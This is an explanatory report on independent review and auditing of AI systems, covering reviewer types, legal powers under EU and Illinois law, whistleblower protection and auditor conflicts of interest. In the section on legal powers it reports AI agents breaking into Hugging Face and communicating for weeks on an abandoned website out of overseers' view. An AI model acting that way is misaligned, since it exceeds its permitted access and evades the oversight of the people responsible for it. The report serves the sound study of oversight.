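# Independent review of AI systems: powers, procedure and follow-up

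## What independent review of AI is and who carries it out

In an independent review of artificial intelligence (AI), people who answer to neither the developer nor the operator of an AI system examine the system or the organisation behind it. The developer builds the system, and the operator, usually called the deployer, uses it on or for other people. One organisation can be both. Reviewers examine welfare-fraud screening and hiring software as well as frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They check whether a system meets standards of transparency, fairness and safety, and how it affects people.

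### Review, audit and evaluation

Review, audit and evaluation overlap in everyday use, but review is the broadest term. An audit is a review that compares evidence with criteria stated in advance and reaches a conclusion on each criterion. An evaluation is a test of the system itself, and *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the word this way for the assessment an auditor runs on a model during an audit. If a tester asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions 1,000 times and gets them three times, the 0.3% rate is an evaluation result. An auditor would compare that rate with the limit the developer promised, and would also want to know who chose the 1,000 requests.

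Other writers define these terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any measurement or analysis of a model, a system or the company that runs it, and verification as confirming one particular claim, such as how much computation went into training. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that under the standards of ISO, the international standards body, people audit processes and evaluate products. This distinction matters in practice because a company can hold a certificate for its management procedures even if no outsider has ever tested its model.

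### What makes a review independent

Auditors traditionally classify audits by who carries them out. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a first-party audit as a company's examination of its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, or hires someone to do it, usually to see whether the supplier has kept to the contract. A public agency that checks facial recognition software for bias before buying it is conducting a second-party audit. Such a check can be thorough, but the agency will soon deploy the software and has its own reasons to want the purchase to go through. The people whose faces the software will scan are not parties to the contract.

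Third-party audits are meant to be independent, but the literature disagrees about how separate from the developer the auditors must be. *AI auditing* (2024) accepts a team of the company's own employees if they are separate enough from the engineers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats internal audits as self-assessment, along with audits by outside contractors who lack strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. The stricter view is better for this report's purposes because an in-house team still answers to the developer, even if its work is excellent.

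A firm hired by the company it reviews is harder to classify. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls such a firm an external auditor and reserves "third-party" for reviewers the company did not hire, including regulators, journalists and non-profits. A hired firm can count as independent if its contract lets it control its methods, its conclusions and the decision to publish, but many contracts do not give it that control.

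Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for independent review even though developers already test their own systems. Developers cannot foresee every risk that their systems pose to outsiders, and they face commercial pressure to release, which can turn into pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite pre-release tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. These cases show that outside testers can find real faults, but they don't show how many faults the testers missed.

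Outside reviewers usually see less than insiders do. They may also lack good tests, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

An evaluator needs more than a separate employer to be independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask for three things: freedom to choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings without undue influence; the practical means to run and repeat the tests; and institutions that can keep the work going. They describe a joint test of AI agents in 2025, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published records do not show it running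 any model. Across twelve African projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed the tests, but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them, were at most partially independent. The sample is small and rests on public documents, but it shows how an evaluator can take part in a test that it could not repeat alone.

### Six kinds of reviewer

The table gives the usual position; details differ between countries. "Compel" here means obtain by legal or contractual right.

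| Reviewer | Who appoints it | What it can compel | What it usually examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | A legislature creates the agency; the government usually names its head | Documents and answers, and often changes or fines, within the limits of its statute | Whether a company or public body obeys a particular law, such as data protection law |
| Public audit offices | A constitution or statute creates the office, which reports to the legislature | Records and explanations from public bodies; it normally recommends and cannot order | Whether government systems are lawful, effective and worth their cost |
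| Equality bodies and ombudsmen | Parliament or government | Powers vary: many can demand files, and some equality bodies can go to court; ombudsmen mostly recommend | Complaints of discrimination or unfair treatment, and the patterns behind them |
| Private auditors | Usually the organisation under review, which also pays | Whatever the contract or an audit law grants | Compliance with a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy |
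| Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company | The AI company, by agreement | Usually only the access that the agreement grants | Frontier models during training, testing and internal use, and the safety practices around them |
| Outside researchers and journalists | Themselves, their editors or their funders | Nothing from private firms; freedom-of-information laws can open some public records | A system's outputs, public documents and the accounts of people affected |

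Few reviewers have both legal power and inside knowledge. A regulator can demand a company's files but may lack the staff to understand them. An embedded evaluator may understand a model nearly as well as its engineers do, but depends on the company's continued consent. Government testing institutes are hard to classify because the state employs their staff, but they have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers.

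The reviewers in the last row have the weakest powers but a strong record. *Outsider Oversight* credits journalists, academics and non-profits with a critical role in exposing flaws in AI systems, even though their work is not conventionally called auditing. It is still independent review, and when a journalist states a criterion and tests a system against it, there is little reason not to call the work an audit.

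### Standards on paper and harm in use

Transparency standards require an organisation to tell people something about a system. California's SB 243, for example, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user would otherwise think it was a person. Safety standards require a developer to control dangers. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they handle specified high-risk situations. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, summarises both duties.

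A fairness standard forbids worse treatment on grounds such as race or sex. If two job applicants named Emily and Lakisha have equal education and experience, a hiring tool should not treat Lakisha worse. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) uses these names to explain how researchers test employers, and the same pair of applications would test a hiring tool.

A system can meet such standards and still cause harm. A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and then give a distressed user terrible advice. Developers write their own safety frameworks, so a developer can comply fully with a weak one. The longest record of this problem comes from airline booking systems, which US regulators monitored for twenty years.

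American Airlines and IBM built a reservation system called SABRE, which went into service in 1960 and later gave travel agents terminals on which they could book most airlines. American's employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight listed, even when it was not the best one. The company began to adjust the ranking in its own favour, which insiders called "screen science". Agents and rival airlines saw that the top flight was often an American one that was slower and more expensive than the alternatives, and the Department of Justice and the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, opened antitrust investigations. Sandvig and colleagues recount that American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system. Every airline-owned system favoured its owner before regulation, according to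 the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997).

In 1984 the Board barred the systems' owners from using an airline's identity to rank flights. It also required them to give anyone who asked the current ranking criteria and the weight of each. Although these rules addressed both fairness and transparency, several owners found ways around them. The rules covered only a system's principal display, so some owners added secondary displays and biased those. Owners could also choose criteria that named no airline but suited their own operations.

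Apollo, the second-largest system, shows how this worked. Its main US owners, United and US Airways, ran hub networks, in which passengers change planes at a central airport. Apollo ranked flights largely by how close their departure was to the traveller's requested time. As a result, inconvenient connections appeared above flights that made a stop but needed no change of plane, which hurt airlines without hubs, such as Alaska and Midwest Express. The ranking criterion looked neutral, and the existing rules did not forbid it.

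The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, had known of this possibility since it reviewed the rules in the early 1990s. It did not act then because the criteria did not seem to distort competition, and a neutral criterion that helps the company that wrote it does not necessarily harm others. Complaints from airlines and travel agents, together with examples of actual Apollo screens, persuaded it to adopt two further display rules in 1997. When American asked for other systems to give less weight to total journey time, its internal documents showed that this factor tended to push its own flights down the list. After the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, the Department's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) set the rules against display bias to expire on 31 July that year.

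To find the Apollo problem, a reviewer had to look at what travel agents saw and what passengers ended up booking, because the harm came from the combination of a ranking formula, the owner's route network and the habits of busy agents. Reading the 1984 rules would not have revealed it. A welfare-fraud score also has to be reviewed by its effects, because it can meet its accuracy target while its mistakes mostly affect claimants who cannot afford to contest them.

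### From booking screens to frontier developers

Algorithm audits also grew out of social science. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination in housing, and researchers later sent employers applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method on internet platforms. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported racial bias in COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The report started a dispute over how to measure fairness that is still not fully settled. Scrutiny often followed public complaint. Twitter confirmed a bias in its image-cropping tool after users noticed in 2020 that it favoured white faces. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which authorities demanded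 money that many people did not owe, led to major public inquiries.

In 2026 Illinois made annual independent audits compulsory for large developers of frontier models, and California provided for audit standards and a register of auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In September the leaders of several frontier companies went further than the law required and promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this commitment but warns that it may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators have editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access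 as highly privileged staff.

The first arrangements differ a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. A month later OpenAI agreed to take in six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with "scoped rules of access" and a right for Apollo to tell the public about the project's limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI's programme falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. That criticism seems fair on the published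 terms, though both programmes are too new to judge by their findings.

### The steps of a review

A full review follows the steps below, but researchers and journalists often have to skip those that require legal powers or the consent of the auditee, the organisation under review.

1. A law, a contract or the auditee's consent gives the reviewer authority to examine the system.
2. Whoever commissions the review chooses a reviewer with the necessary skills and no stake in the result.
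3. The reviewer decides what to examine and turns each standard into criteria that evidence can settle.
4. The reviewer obtains access to the system, its data, the relevant records and the staff who know them.
5. The reviewer checks whether the auditee has made the disclosures it owes and whether they are true.
6. The reviewer tests the auditee's safety claims and investigates any incidents.
7. The reviewer measures whether the system treats groups differently, and looks for vulnerable people whose losses disappear in the average.
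8. The reviewer reports its findings, the evidence for them and the limits of its access.
9. The auditee makes specific corrections, each with a named owner and a deadline.
10. The reviewer returns to test the corrections, and repeats the review when the system or its use changes.

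## Establishing the reviewer's legal powers

A reviewer who works by the auditee's consent sees only what the auditee agrees to show. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms, supplied data on a single week of the agents' activity and limited other access. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. Blumenthal asked whether METR had received data about that site, but as a single senator he could only request an answer. An investigator with a legal right to the complete logs could have checked directly.

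### What each power makes possible

A reviewer without the power to demand documents and logs can test how a system behaves today, but may be unable to establish how it behaved in the past or what its developer knew at the time. For example, a benefits agency may no longer run the version of the software that wrongly flagged a claimant.

A reviewer's power to order companies to preserve evidence matters because they routinely delete logs and replace models. Under the text of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

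An organisation's records of its decisions seldom include the doubts of its staff. By questioning staff, a reviewer might learn that caseworkers accept nearly every risk score because they have no time to read the file, although the manual tells them to use their own judgment. Without interviews, it is hard to tell whether a written safeguard works in practice.

Testing lets the reviewer check a developer's claim independently. If a developer reports that its hiring tool treats men and women alike, the reviewer needs to run the tool on job applications of its choice or recalculate the result from raw data. EU product law lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, which makes it harder for a company to prepare a better version for the inspector.

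The power to inspect premises matters less for software than for food factories, but it can be the only remedy when an auditee conceals which records exist. A reviewer who can only request records in writing has to trust the replies, whereas inspectors can copy data from the machines that hold it.

A reviewer who cannot publish can report only to the audited organization or whoever commissioned the work. People harmed by the system may never learn that they have a claim, and another agency may buy the same product.

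If a reviewer cannot order correction or withdrawal, a system can keep running even after the reviewer has proved it harmful. Public audit offices normally lack these powers and rely on parliaments and the press to embarrass those who ignore their recommendations.

Penalties back up all the reviewer's other powers. A company has a reason to withhold its logs if it would lose less by withholding them than by revealing them, so the penalty for obstruction matters as much as the penalty for the original breach.

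### National authorities under the EU's AI Act

Each EU country has regulators, called market surveillance authorities, that check products on sale and act against unsafe ones. The AI Act extends their work to AI systems. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including tools for hiring and for deciding who receives public benefits.

For these systems, the authorities can demand full access to the developer's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can see source code only after a reasoned request, and only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Leaving source code until last suits most reviews, because a trained model learns its behaviour from data, and the data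 often reveal more about unfair treatment than the code does. It works less well when a developer is deliberately concealing something, since the developer can argue that the authority has not yet tried everything else.

An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must require its correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market. Under Article 82, the authority can also require changes to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

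Hardly any of this applies yet to hiring or welfare tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It did not change the rules on data and source code, but it postponed the high-risk duties that those rules help to enforce. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

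Systems already on the market before those dates generally become subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare-screening tool in use today could therefore run for more than three years before it has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Act's bans on certain practices already apply.

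Article 77 gives a separate right to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Before the amendment, these bodies could directly demand documentation on listed high-risk uses. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the developer or deployer if necessary and provide it. But the right now covers any information or documentation that companies or authorities create or keep under the Act, if the body needs it for its mandate.

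If the files do not show whether someone's rights have been violated, the body can ask for technical testing of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test and involve the body closely. An equality body with few engineers may gain from this help, but it has to wait for another agency. The only time limits are "without undue delay" for documents and "a reasonable time" for tests.

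### The European Commission's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems whose developer also built the general-purpose model inside them, which would normally include a company's chatbot running on its own model. The second is systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

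The AI Office received a nearly complete set of powers in July 2026. It can send a company a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer, but a misleading answer can be fined. It can also compel a full answer by formal decision. It can order a company to give access to its system, explain the system and retain data. Inspectors may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge checks whether the coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

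A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, and name the companies. It may also appoint independent experts and auditors to assist it, so private reviewers can work backed by its official powers.

Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU. Many of the largest developers keep most of their engineers and training records in the United States, so a search of a European sales office might find little. Orders for remote access, backed by fines based on worldwide turnover, will probably matter more than inspections.

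The amendment did not change Articles 88 to 94, which govern the general-purpose models themselves. The Commission can demand documents and information from a model's developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using a programming interface or the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

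The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026. They do not allow it to enter premises, so it has stronger inspection powers over a chatbot than over the model the chatbot runs on.

### Data protection and platform law

For public-sector systems in Europe, the most useful powers today come from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 58 lets national data protection authorities demand information, carry out audits, obtain all the personal data they need and enter premises. They can also order an organisation to change how it uses personal data, or to stop. They can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

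Authorities have used these powers on automated systems. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for using childcare benefit applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month until the company made changes. The GDPR covers only personal data, so an authority can examine a welfare score closely but has little basis for examining whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

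The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. These services must also give internal data to academic and other non-profit researchers studying systemic risks, such as harm to fundamental rights or to minors, if a national regulator approves the project. They must let qualifying researchers study public data as well. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly because it had obstructed this access.

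### Illinois SB 315

The strongest audit law in the United States is a state law, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

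The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model must be audited if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published the required safety framework and reports, and whether it follows the framework in practice.

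The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the task, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies.

The auditor's signed report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and audit section;
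- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have real authority;
- the names of the people who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them;
- the methods used and the kinds of information examined.

Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions, within the Act's limits, and must describe and justify each one as far as secrecy allows. Even state officials have a right only to the redacted copy, so they will find it difficult to judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure.

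Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The punishable acts include failing to have an audit, but obstructing one is not listed separately. If a developer kept important files from its auditor, the Attorney General would probably have to argue that the audit did not meet the Act's requirements.

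The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A hiring model that rejected disabled applicants for years could fall outside this definition.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law that requires independent audits of frontier models. In his letter, Blumenthal promoted the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The Great American AI Act is a draft, and the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce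 it.

Federal policy currently relies largely on voluntary commitments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its programme for outside assessors as fulfilling a promise under the White House Accord, and that nobody forced the company to do it.

### Powers on paper and in use

| Regime | Powers on paper | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: market surveillance authorities | Documents, data, tests, inspection, source code as a last resort, correction, withdrawal, fines | Duties for high-risk hiring and welfare tools start in December 2027 |
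| AI Act: fundamental-rights bodies | Files through the market surveillance authority; tests on request | Most high-risk files need not exist before December 2027 |
| AI Act: AI Office, for certain AI systems | All of the powers above, plus retention orders, questioning of staff and daily penalties | Available only since summer 2026 |
| AI Act: Commission, for general-purpose models | Documents, evaluation of the model, risk reduction, withdrawal, fines; no entry to premises | Enforceable only since August 2026 |
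| GDPR: data protection authorities | Information, audits, entry to premises, orders to change or stop, fines | Dutch fine over childcare benefits (2021); Italian order on ChatGPT (2023) |
| DSA: auditors, researchers and the Commission | Annual audits, researcher access to data, fines | Platforms undergo yearly audits; fine on X (2025) |
| Illinois SB 315: private auditors and the Attorney General | Necessary materials, a published report, penalties; no order to withdraw a model | None; the first audits are due in 2028 |

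The legal regimes that grant the widest powers over AI have been tested least in practice. So a reviewer who wants to examine a European welfare or hiring system in 2026 should probably start with the GDPR, even though it was written for personal data rather than automated decisions in general.

### Protection for staff and outside researchers

Reviewers often learn where to look from someone inside the organisation. Employees who fear dismissal will answer narrowly or say nothing, and a formal right to question them cannot fully remove that fear. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half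 the signatories withheld their names.

The issue came up again around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect it with METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons for the dismissals.

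Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He says that communicating with METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

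Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says she had access to it for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information to The Information, a news outlet that had reported security concerns about an OpenAI model.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it is unwilling or unable to publish, and Korbak's explanation is based on his own report of a conversation. But if policies were changing during the investigation, staff could not know in advance what they were allowed to tell METR. A written agreement on who may share what with an outside investigator would have protected the company's secrets and its employees.

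Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow outside access. The work with METR has not ended, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR in November as one of four outside assessors. The fear of narrower access has more support, because NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz both describe the pilot as more restrictive than promised.

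Whistleblower laws might not have helped Korbak. From 2027, the Illinois Act will protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It would not protect them for disclosing the same information to an outside evaluator such as METR. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to reports of violations. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, but it mainly protects reports to the employer or the authorities, and protects public disclosure only under stricter conditions.

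Researchers outside a company may need to create fictitious users or collect data automatically to test its website for discrimination, but many companies' terms of service prohibit both. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers.

US researchers also worried that breaking a website's terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Christian Sandvig, who had helped develop algorithm audits, and other researchers challenged the law in court. In 2020 a federal court found that breaching a consumer website's terms was not by itself a crime under the act. Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract, and defending even a weak lawsuit can ruin a small research group.

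A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith, avoid unnecessary harm and report serious flaws responsibly. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. A company can adopt this promise quickly, but it can also withdraw it and may decide who counts as acting in good faith. Research access under the DSA has a firmer basis, because a regulator decides who qualifies and can penalise a platform that refuses.

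### Trade secrets, cost and duplication

Developers have serious reasons to resist compulsory access. A frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cost a great deal to produce, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. The AI Act therefore limits authorities to strictly necessary data, which they must secure and delete when no longer needed. The Illinois rules let a developer keep the material on its own premises.

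Precautions to protect secrecy seem reasonable unless they weaken the evidence. For example, a reviewer who cannot keep notes may be unable to defend a finding that the developer disputes. Secrecy can justify controlling where the reviewer reads a document, but it is a poor reason to withhold the document altogether.

Some secrecy rules also apply where people are least able to protect themselves. If an immigration or asylum authority develops its own high-risk system, it must keep the technical documentation on its premises, and only market surveillance authority staff with security clearance may see it. Few asylum seekers could discover a faulty score from such a system without those officials' help.

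Cost is a stronger objection for small developers than for large ones. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford an annual audit, and Illinois also makes such companies pay the state's costs of administering the Act. For a small firm that sells one hiring tool, yearly audits could take a large share of its income. Powers used only on suspicion cost such firms much less, but authorities have to notice a problem first. Lawmakers acknowledged in the European amendment that late technical standards and late preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This supports a delay for companies, although people already affected by high-risk systems would also have to wait for protection.

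Careful drafting can prevent some duplication between laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. Illinois sensibly allows the state to accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal requirements are equivalent or stricter, including on independent audits. The law firm Cooley raises a harder problem, that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A developer that fears this may write less down or route the work through its lawyers to keep it confidential. Record-keeping duties can limit the first response, but no law can force people to put their doubts in writing.

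Voluntary access is also faster. METR published a detailed report about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, while Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028. But compulsory powers are most valuable when the auditee has something to hide, and in the Hugging Face case most of the disputed facts fell outside the one week of data that METR reportedly received. A legal right to complete logs would have let METR examine the remaining weeks without OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI could still have offered more.

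## Choosing, paying and licensing the reviewer

A reviewer with full legal access may still go easy on an auditee that chose it, pays it or might later hire its staff. Most audit markets have these conflicts of interest, and even the Illinois law lets each developer hire its own auditor.

### How an auditee influences its reviewer

A company can ask several audit firms how they would approach the work and hire the one that sounds most lenient. Firms see which of them win contracts, so a reputation for leniency becomes valuable even if nobody lies.

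Repeat business adds to the pressure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The bias may be unconscious, since auditors deeply involved in a client's affairs may find it hard to stay impartial.

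The prospect of a job can influence an evaluator just as fees can. An evaluator who hopes to join an AI company has a reason not to embarrass it, even if their current employer is scrupulous.

Auditees can also control the terms of a review. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate case by case, so outsiders rarely learn who set the scope or who could block publication. Evaluators also need the developer's cooperation to test its next model, which puts pressure even on those who accept no money.

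### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this influence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996, heavily polluting plants must send the regulator an annual audit. The plants in the experiment hired and paid private firms to do the audits, and the firms' staff were supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and wastewater.

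Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. The rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and to get a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

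Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left 240 under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit.
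- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat tests. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers ordered the same repeat tests at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the repeat tests found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

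The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings.

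About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. The effect is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

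The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator treated large violations much more harshly than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where an honest report was likely to bring a severe response from the regulator.

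The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. They say auditors could take the higher fee without reporting accurately if nobody repeated their tests, and that a reputation for leniency would still win them business if they were not assigned at random.

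The estimated cost is about $1,300 per plant, and the estimated benefits, which are more tentative, are $7,300. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits whom.

### What carries over to AI

The incentives are much the same in AI review. Gujarat already had qualified, certified auditors and limits on how long they could serve a client, yet the system still produced false reports. The results from audit firms that worked under both systems are especially relevant to AI, because they suggest that screening out bad auditors would have achieved much less than changing who chose and paid them.

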